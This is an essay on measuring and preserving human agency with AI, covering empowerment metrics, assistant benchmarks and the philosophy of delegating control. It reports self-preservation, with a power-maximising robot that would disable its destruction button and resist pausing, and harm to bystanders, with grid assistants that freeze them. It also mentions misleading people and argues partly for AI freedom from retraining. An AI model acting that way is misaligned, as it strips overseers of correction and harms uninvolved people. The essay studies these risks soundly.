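Suppose Ana stands on a floor of square tiles and can stay where she is or step in any of four directions. She can reach five squares, so her empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If a robot blocks two of the neighboring squares with boxes, she can reach only three, and her empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. If the robot carries her to the same square whatever she does, her empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. She is then close to being an object of management, since her decisions don't affect where she ends up.

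Unreliable actions carry less information. Two buttons that always produce two different results give Ana one bit. If each button produces the other's result 10% of the time, she has only 0.53 bits.

Empowerment appeals to AI designers because a system could increase Ana's without knowing what she wants, for example by clearing the boxes away and letting her decide where to go. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) extends the measure to a person who watches what happens and adjusts as she goes. It counts bits over the whole period, so the total can be compared with the log₂ *N* bits needed to single out one of *N* goals. If Ana might have any of five goals but her actions can produce only three distinguishable courses of events, a robot can't work out from those events alone which of the five she has.

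### What an empowerment-maximising AI would get wrong

Empowerment measures how many options a person has, regardless of their value. If Raz's man in the pit can choose any one of the day's 24 hours to eat in, he has 4.58 bits of empowerment. Ana, who can choose among three occupations, has 1.58. A system that maximised empowerment would rank his position above hers, although his choices are all trivial and hers could shape her next 20 years.

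The measure also assumes that people use their options perfectly. A panel with 1,000 unlabelled buttons, each with a different effect, scores almost 10 bits, even if Ana doesn't know what any of them does. Two of her neighbours might understand the panel and gain a great deal from it, but all three would get the same score.

An assistant that helps one person can also disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. Each grid contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. Some assistants learned to raise the user's empowerment, using a variant of the measure based on how she actually behaves. Others learned to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if she had less influence over her future than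 with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Grids with a disempowered bystander: assistant raises user's empowerment | Same: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure covers 100 random layouts. The paper's definition includes any loss of influence, however small, so rates near 50% could arise even if the assistant helped bystanders about as often as it hurt them, but chance can't explain the 96%. Yang and colleagues suspect that assistants inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it. Other assistants parked on the square the bystander wanted, or left her boxed into a corner because freeing her didn't help the user.

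When the researchers trained an assistant to raise the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander, it improved the bystander's position in 52% of the 106 layouts where the version trained to empower only the user had harmed her. In the rest, the new training made no significant difference, and the user reached her goals less often. Ana's neighbour, who never wanted an assistant, was this kind of bystander when the benefits counter closed.

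### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to repair these faults. They start from goals instead of states. For each goal a person might have, the AI system estimates the probability *V* that she would achieve it, given her mistakes, her habits and what she expects others to do. Her power is then:

W = log₂ (sum of V² over all possible goals)

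Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes Ana can reliably bring about. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2 and she has one bit of power. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible results between them, she can give any one result a probability of at most one half. The sum is then 4 × ¼ = 1, and she has no power.

The measure also accounts for the confusion a long menu can cause. Suppose Ana is seven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any one of the others.

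| Options on the menu | Chance that Ana gets the one she wants | Empowerment, in bits | Heitzig and Potham's power, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 58% | 2.58 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 19% | 4.91 | 0.18 |

An AI system that maximised empowerment would offer Ana as many options as it could, while one that maximised this measure would stop at six. Six options are clearly better than 30, but many people would rather have two and nearly always get the right one. An exponent larger than 2 would make the system offer fewer options, so whoever sets the exponent decides how much error Ana should accept in exchange for more options.

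Trivial goals still count, so the man in the pit would score well. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) mentions that the system could give more weight to goals people are likely to have. This would help, but the system would then have to form beliefs about what people want, which the approach was meant to avoid.

The AI system combines different people's power by adding up 2^(−W) for each person, where W is that person's power in bits, and tries to keep the total low. (This leaves out an adjustment for changes over time.) Someone with no power adds 1 to the total, someone with one bit adds ½, and someone with three bits adds ⅛. If Ana and one neighbour have a bit each, the total is 1. Taking away Ana's last choice would raise her part to 1, and the neighbour's part is always above zero, so no gain to the neighbour could make up for her loss.

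This protection fails with more neighbours. If Ana and two neighbours have one bit each, the sum is 1.5. If the system takes Ana's bit and raises each neighbour to three bits, the sum falls to 1.25, so the system would prefer that outcome. The 2026 paper shows how to strengthen the protection by multiplying *W* by a larger number in the exponent. Protecting Ana against the combined gains of 1,000 neighbours would take a multiplier of about 10. But one person with no power would then count as much as 1,024 people with one bit each, and the system might neglect a whole town to slightly improve one person's chances.

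Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version on one robot and one simulated person in a small grid, where a locked door stood between the person and her goal. Although the robot didn't know the goal, it learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This is encouraging, but a test with only one person doesn't show how the measure would trade one person's power against another's.

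Most of their other results are mathematical. A robot using the measure would commit in advance to how it will respond to orders, because knowing this helps people plan. It would also ask people to confirm their orders. In one example from Heitzig and Potham's follow-up, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The robot does best by asking her to confirm once, which cuts the chance that it carries out the wrong order to about 1%.

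The same robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because that would permanently end its help. It would normally let people pause it, but not if they did so too often or if its help made too large a difference to their power. This is a serious flaw for reversibility. If Ana's skills fade over years of relying on the robot, the difference it makes to her power grows, and so does its reason to keep her from switching it off. It might also mislead people about what others will do if that helped them coordinate.

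Heitzig and Potham aren't sure such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase human power as the system measures it. But an off switch is most useful when that measurement is wrong. They do suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start behaving randomly or even work against people, which would give it a reason to reduce people's dependence on it.

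### Assistants that stop when there is something to decide

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler idea to train real language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start well, then write a long block based on a wrong guess about what the programmer intends. The researchers wanted the assistant to write the obvious part and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

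Researchers took AI-written attempts at 4,138 programming-competition problems and used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation of the code was. They then trained a coding assistant to suggest the longest continuation that remained predictable enough. Their reasoning is that a programmer has little influence while typing code that anyone could have guessed, so the assistant should write that part and leave the rest to her. The method needs no user ratings, which matters because people often give high ratings to answers that take over their decisions.

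When another AI model played the programmer, the trained assistants raised its success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% compared with assistants trained on fixed-length continuations, nearly tripling it. The researchers also asked 18 people to try the new assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
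| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Participants preferred an assistant that did less, but there were only 18 of them, and the problems all came from programming competitions. Ellis and colleagues didn't test whether participants understood their programs better or felt more in control of them.

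The method could go wrong outside programming because a predictable choice can still be important. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could act automatically when they can infer that the person would predictably take the same action. That works for paying Ana's rent. But if she has accepted the assistant's last 40 recommendations, she will very likely accept the next one too, so the assistant could stop asking. Mitelut and colleagues treat growing predictability as a sign that people are losing agency, whereas under this method it would be a reason for the assistant to take over more. A sensible compromise would be for the assistant to rely on predictability for steps that are easy to undo, and to ask about the others however confident it is.

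### HumanAgencyBench

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary AI assistants already support their users' agency. They chose six behaviours and used an AI model to write 500 test messages for each. A second model, OpenAI's o3, graded the replies. Every reply started with 10 points and lost some for each listed fault, such as giving the answer to a student who had asked only for guidance. The table shows the average score for 25 models from five companies, as a percentage of full marks.

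| Behaviour | What the test message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | A request with crucial information missing | 24.2% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | An invitation to become the user's partner, friend or professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Encouraging learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Deferring important decisions | A request to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
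| Correcting misinformation | A paragraph with one false statement | 39.6% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | An unusual value that conflicts with, say, earning more money | 42.1% |

Asking clarifying questions was the weakest behaviour on average, but it had improved the most. Twelve of the older models scored under 10%, while four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. Other scores got worse. On social boundaries, versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90%, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores changed so much between generations that they are a poor guide to the assistants people use in late 2026.

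Models that were good at one behaviour were often bad at another. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. In those tests, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and models lost points for steering her back towards money. xAI's models did well where supporting agency mostly meant going along with the user, but did worst on deferring decisions and keeping social boundaries, which required resisting the user. The benchmark combines respecting users' requests with protecting users from some of them, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

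To check o3's grading, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human grade, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. This makes o3 look like a reasonable grader, but the low agreement among people suggests that they don't share a clear idea of what supporting agency means. For example, someone who decided after long thought to treat a chatbot as a friend could fairly object that a model that refuses that role has reduced her control over her own life.

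The tests are in English, and each consists of a single message and reply, so they can't detect the slow steering that Mitelut and colleagues fear. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train for higher scores. A model could easily learn to end every reply with a question, which would add to Ana's 40 daily approvals without giving her more control. The benchmark is more useful for spotting changes that a company hasn't announced, like the fall in Claude's scores on social boundaries.

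### An agent that owes loyalty to its user

An assistant can pass all these tests and still send Ana to its maker's partners for insurance. The law could remedy this by requiring loyalty, as it does of lawyers and trustees. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies holding personal data should have similar duties, and called such companies information fiduciaries. The case for these duties is stronger for an agent that spends its user's money and signs her up for things.

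Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't put its users first if it earns money by exploiting their attention or data, and that its directors also have duties to shareholders. A 2012 study of human advisers gives some reason to take this seriously. Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained actors posing as clients to financial advisers in the Boston area. The advisers often recommended funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

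A duty of loyalty would therefore work best together with rules about money. Since the end of 2012, Britain has banned financial advisers from taking commission on new investments they recommend to ordinary customers, who pay for the advice directly. The same rule for AI agents would remove one large conflict of interest, though people like Ana might then struggle to afford an agent. Auditors could look for hidden conflicts by sending an agent 1,000 pairs of requests that differ only in whether its maker earns something from one of the options. The agent would not be loyal if it recommended that option more often when its maker earned something from it.

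The law would also have to define what an agent must be loyal to. If it serves only Ana's current wishes, it faces Mitelut's problem, but if it serves her interests as it sees them, it could overrule her whenever it disagreed. The professional rules for American lawyers offer a workable division. The client decides the aims of the case, including whether to accept a settlement, while the lawyer has more freedom over how to pursue them. This resembles the plan in which Ana sets the goal, limits and review points and leaves the paperwork to her assistant. Lawyers also may not lie to a court for a client. AI agents would need similar limits, because a perfectly loyal agent with no other duties would act like the assistant in Yang's grid that freezes the bystander.

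Even loyal agents can differ greatly in quality, and market prices could widen the difference. Suppose a better agent costs an extra 1,000 a year and saves its user 3% on everything she buys. It is worth buying only if she spends more than about 33,300 a year. Ana spends 18,000, so she would save only 540 and sensibly declines. Someone who spends a million would save 30,000. Ana therefore gets slightly worse terms than richer people on almost everything, even though nobody has cheated her, and her landlord may well have the better agent too.

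A decent public agent, free to everyone, would reduce this disadvantage. It would help Ana most when she deals with companies and offices. It would help less when she competes with her neighbours for the same flat, since better agents for all of them wouldn't create another flat. It also couldn't be fully independent if the state both ran it and decided her benefits claim.

### What an assistant can't give its user

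Suppose Ana's assistant is loyal, gets full marks on HumanAgencyBench and asks her about everything that matters. The state then cuts her transfer by a third. The assistant can explain the new rule, find an error in the office's calculation and draft a strong appeal. It can't make the office answer, replace the lost income or give her a vote on the rule. If its maker triples the price, the assistant can tell her, but she will still have to pay unless another company offers something similar. Laws and institutions also have to provide the minimum level of human participation in public decisions that Moon and Boudreaux recommend, because no single user's assistant can create it.

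*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* points out that a small number of people currently make most of the important choices in AI development. It identifies stages at which the public could have a say, from deciding whether to build a system for a given purpose to choosing its data, training objectives and acceptable trade-offs. People without technical training could take part through deliberative meetings or organisations that represent them.

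Heitzig and Potham's measure shows why this matters even for a system whose only purpose is to empower people. One number in the measure determines how many neighbours' gains could justify taking away Ana's last choice, and another determines how much future power counts compared with power today. Engineers can work out the effects of each setting, but Ana and her neighbours would have to live with them, and they have no more say in those numbers than they had in the closing of the benefits counter.

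## Should people keep control if AI would decide better?

If Ana and her neighbours got a say in how AI systems weigh one person's power against another's, they might choose badly. An AI system that decided better could make them healthier, richer and happier than they would make themselves. It isn't obvious that people should keep control in that case.

### What human control could cost

About 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year, according to the World Health Organization. If AI drivers could prevent four in five of those deaths, a worldwide right to drive oneself would lead to roughly 950,000 avoidable deaths a year. People who die in crashes lose their agency too, so this isn't simply a choice between agency and welfare.

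The risks of human control also often fall on people other than those who enjoy it. Ana can reasonably risk her own health to make her own decisions, but if she votes for a worse hospital policy, other people's children bear the risk. The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks voters' incompetence can justify limits on who takes part in politics. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that rule by a superintelligent AI system would take this argument to its logical extreme.

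AI might be morally better than people too. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* observes that people find it very easy to ignore the suffering of strangers, and that machines with higher standards might limit people's freedom to behave badly. Abolishing slavery took a freedom away from slaveholders, and hardly anyone now regrets it. People would not necessarily be miserable with less to decide, since most who choose to retire seem content.

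But people could have many of these benefits without giving up control for good. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, partly because politicians were tempted to cut them before elections. Parliament can still repeal the arrangement, and the Treasury can give the Bank instructions in an extreme economic emergency. As Rost explains, this kind of delegation works because those who delegate can monitor the results and take the power back. A society could let AI drive every car on the same terms. The dispute is therefore about whether people should keep the power to take back the decisions they hand to AI.

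Using that power can do harm. Suppose an AI system gets 99% of benefits claims right. Human reviewers catch half of its errors but wrongly reverse 2% of its correct decisions. In 10,000 claims, they fix 50 errors and create 198 new ones. They would do more good than harm only if they wrongly reversed fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions. A welfarist, who thinks that only people's well-being ultimately matters, would close the review office.

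### Three reasons to keep it

The calculation assumes that mistakes are separate, equally serious and easy to recognise afterwards, none of which is true of mistakes about what is good for people. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. An AI system trained on the best medical opinion of 1960 would have steered gay men towards treatment and scored very well by the standards of the time. The association changed its position partly because gay activists disrupted its meetings and argued with its members. One reason for people to keep control is that they can correct mistakes, including mistakes about their own good that the experts share.

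Some goods also exist only if people act. Ana achieves something by climbing a mountain that she wouldn't achieve by taking a helicopter to the top. But achievement may not require much control. Millions of people still play chess, although computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and an AI system in charge of everything could likewise leave people plenty to achieve. Self-government does require control, because it consists of people settling shared matters by their own decisions. A student council doesn't govern the school if the head teacher can overrule it whenever she likes, even if its members learn a lot from their debates.

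Finally, control may be valuable in itself. Many people would rather run their own lives somewhat badly than have someone else run them well, even if control brings them no other benefit. If they are right, a good life includes some control, and an AI system that understood good lives perfectly would leave people with some. A system that took every decision away from Ana to make her happier would have misjudged her welfare. However, even a perfect system would still decide how much control she had.

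If the AI system never made mistakes, people would have nothing to correct, so the first reason for keeping control would disappear. The other two reasons would remain, but neither shows that people should keep control regardless of how many lives are lost as a result. Ana could sensibly give up some achievement, and even some say over her town, to save her neighbour's daughter.

But nobody could know that they were dealing with such a system. Raz thought an authority could be legitimate if following its orders helped people do what they already had reason to do. Rost explains that this doesn't require people to understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. They can do that for a system that drives cars, because crashes are easy to count. It is much harder for a system that plans a country's next 50 years, and harder still if the system also influences what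 people count as success. The first reason is therefore probably the most important in practice, although it is the only one that wouldn't apply to an infallible AI system.

Even an AI system that had always decided correctly might not have the right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better is therefore entitled to be in charge. A dietician may know exactly what Ana should eat, but that doesn't give him the right to control what she eats.

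### The kindly master

The idea that even a kind master's slave is unfree goes back to the Roman republicans. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, illustrates it with a row of open doors and a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. A person can walk through whichever door she likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets her. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's power standby control, and it makes her unfree even if he wishes he didn't have it.

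The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who gets better at reading his master's moods. His master interferes with him less each year, but it would be strange to say that the slave is becoming free. *Digital Domination* (2025) adds that a slave will tailor his actions to his master's wishes, so the master can control him without interfering. If Ana noticed that an AI system approved more requests from people who sounded cheerful, she would probably start to sound cheerful.

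*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's argument to superintelligent AI. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Even a well-treated dog can roam the house only as long as its owner allows it. Sparrow concludes that making a superintelligent system friendly wouldn't preserve human freedom, and that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has strong reason to halt research that might lead to it.

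A welfarist can object that if the doorkeeper is certain never to shut a door, Ana's life goes just as it would without him, apart from any worry he causes her. Some philosophers suspect that "domination" is only an obscure word for insecurity. Republicans reply that improving a master or reducing his power can each make a slave safer, but only reducing his power makes the slave freer. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much the extra freedom is worth. A parent who accepted a kind master to get medicine for a sick child would not be making an obvious mistake.

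*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) uses a definition of domination that is more lenient towards those who use power kindly. Assisting a person means supporting her choices because they matter to her own idea of a good life, while dominating her means shaping her conduct towards other goals without regard for that idea. A considerate AI system could therefore have power over people without dominating them. But a system that added five years to someone's life by keeping her from everything she cared about would still dominate her, even though it made her healthier.

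Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligent AI system would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. He imagines two futures in which humanity becomes decadent and fearful and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might rival it. In the first, the AI system can't act against people's interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the second, the AI system can do so and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, so people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone can still stop them when that is right. He notes that many people want God to exist, although God would dominate them in the same way.

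The example shows that nobody should have unlimited power over others, as Mill also believed, but not that an AI system should overrule people for their own good. Luck also relies on the example of parents, who need some unchecked power over their children. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that children's rights improved families by limiting that power, and parents normally lose most of it when their children grow up. Luck himself isn't confident that a superintelligent system would be the right kind of master.

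### Rules that nobody can change

Perhaps engineers could keep an AI system from being people's master by binding it with rules it can't alter. Sparrow accepts that people would remain free if the system were *unable* to act against their interests, rather than merely unwilling. He doubts that anyone could build such a system, and he warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. He also wonders whether something so constrained would count as an agent. Luck makes the good point in reply that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

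Whether the bound system would dominate anyone depends on what makes power arbitrary. On one view, power isn't arbitrary if effective and publicly known rules reliably control it. On another view, the people affected must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If she asks for the key tonight, Bob can refuse without dominating her, because he is following her instructions.

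| What the AI system does | Do rules control its power? | Do the people affected control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever it judges best | No | No |
| Serves people's interests as it understands them | Hardly | No |
| Follows detailed rules that nobody can change | Yes | No |
| Follows detailed rules that voters can change | Yes | Yes, if they can tell whether it complies |

The two views disagree only about the third system. The first view seems better as an account of domination, because a system with no discretion has no will for anyone to be subject to. Pettit wrote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) that laws made in a non-arbitrary way restrict people only as natural obstacles do. But Raz's man in the pit lacks control over his life even though nobody dominates him. People living under bad rules that they can't change would also lack control over their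 lives, whether or not they had a master.

A system with no discretion would also be of limited use. No set of rules covers every case, so someone has to interpret the rules. A rule broad enough to cover everything, such as "protect people's health", leaves most decisions to the interpreter. The more an AI system can do for Ana in situations nobody foresaw, the closer it gets to the second row of the table.

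The fourth system is the most attractive, but Rost argues that it may not be available if AI becomes far more capable than people. Courts, auditors and parliaments normally act as separate checks, but they would start to fail together if they all depended on people understanding decisions that people couldn't understand. He thinks better institutions could limit such a system's scope and make it more resilient, but not solve the problem of domination. This may be too pessimistic for decisions whose results show up quickly, because people can judge those without following the reasoning.

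On a more hopeful view, a superintelligent AI system could run the world around people and still leave their choices to them, because it could adopt non-coercion as one of its aims. Similarly, the laws of physics govern every atom in a person's body, yet the person still makes their own decisions.

The comparison fails because physical laws are fixed, while an AI system might be able to change its decisions. If it could, it would be a doorkeeper, even if it rarely shut a door; otherwise, it would be the third system in the table. In this scenario, the AI would also permanently set how much matter and energy people received, and it might deny them access to anything they could use to do harm. Ana's choices within those limits could be entirely her own, which matters a great deal. But she and everyone else together could never change the limits, so they would have individual agency but very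 little collective agency.

### AI systems with claims of their own

The argument so far has assumed that only people's control matters. *Consider granting AIs freedom* builds on Salib and Goldstein's practical case for AI property rights and adds a moral one. If satisfying preferences is what matters, favouring people's preferences over those of equally sophisticated AI systems seems arbitrary.

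Handing control to AI can be compared to handing the world to the next generation, which few parents see as a disaster, even if their children want different things. Most people would be horrified if someone genetically engineered a child to want only to serve her parents, but developers try to build something like this when they build obedient AI.

Pettit's argument can also support this side. If some AI systems are agents whose interests matter, then people who can retrain or delete them at will are their masters, and treating them kindly isn't enough. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system has such interests, but it would be hard to argue that Ana should be free from a kindly master while denying that the same argument could ever apply to a machine.

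However, AIs could have a claim to some control without having a claim to all of it. *Consider granting AIs freedom* itself recommends combining rights with some controls, and opposes granting every right an AI system requests. The comparison with children also supports sharing power, since grown children don't normally take away their parents' votes. A strict utilitarian might let billions of AI preferences outweigh everyone else's, but the same reasoning would let any large majority ignore a minority.

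Sharing power fairly would be difficult in practice. With one vote per mind, a system that copied itself ten million times could outvote every adult in Sweden. A reader of the essay also objected that rights would only move the line that some AI systems want to cross, and compared granting them to giving burglars money so that they stop sneaking about. The essay's author replied that most systems, like most people, would gain more from trade than from crime. The reader answered that people cooperate largely because they have a strong desire to fit in, which AI systems might not have. This seems a good reason to be cautious about which rights to grant, but it doesn't show that AI systems have no moral claim to any.

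### Giving up control for good

People might also agree to hand over control permanently. Mill considered the individual case in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that the law shouldn't enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because freedom doesn't include being allowed to give it up. Society normally leaves a person's choices alone out of respect for his liberty, and because what he chooses is evidence of what is good for him, or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices, so the fact that he stays a slave doesn't show that slavery is good for him or bearable.

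This rules out the contract, but Ana may still follow an AI system's advice on everything until she dies, provided she can stop on any day she chooses. If the system decides better, she has good reason to carry on, so she loses fairly little by keeping the option to stop. She might stop for a bad reason, but a waiting period like Andrea's would make that less likely. A country could likewise require two votes, held a year apart, before it took an important task back from AI.

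If the AI system never erred, part of Mill's argument would fail, because the system would have better evidence of Ana's good than her choices provide. His claim that the freedom to give up all later freedom isn't worth protecting would remain. That claim is hard to defend when people give up their freedom to escape hunger. About a thousand years ago, a woman called Geatfleda in northern England freed a number of slaves, including people who had given themselves to her in return for food during bad times. They had probably chosen well, given the alternative. But the document that freed them also freed one couple's offspring, "born and unborn", who would otherwise have inherited slavery without choosing it.

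Mill noted that the law doesn't hold people to agreements that violate the rights of third parties. If every living adult voted to give AI permanent control, their grandchildren would be third parties. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every law should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that the dead leave improvements behind, that some debts benefit later generations, and that a country whose laws kept lapsing would be unstable. Madison was right that each generation has to bind the next to some extent, but the next generation can still repeal a law or renegotiate a debt. After a permanent surrender of control to AI, it couldn't revise anything important.

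A generation that turned down useful AI would also harm its successors, possibly severely. For those who died for lack of a treatment, the harm would be permanent. But the survivors could still reverse the decision, which they couldn't do if people had permanently surrendered control to AI.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raises a stranger difficulty. A change as large as handing control to AI would affect who met whom and when they had children, so most people born later would owe their existence to it. If their lives were worth living, the handover wouldn't have made them worse off. But someone born into slavery whose parents met on a plantation can still object to being a slave, even though she wouldn't have existed without slavery.

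Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. This binds later generations in order to protect their power to decide. A similar clause could let people delegate any task to AI but forbid them to give up the power to take the task back.
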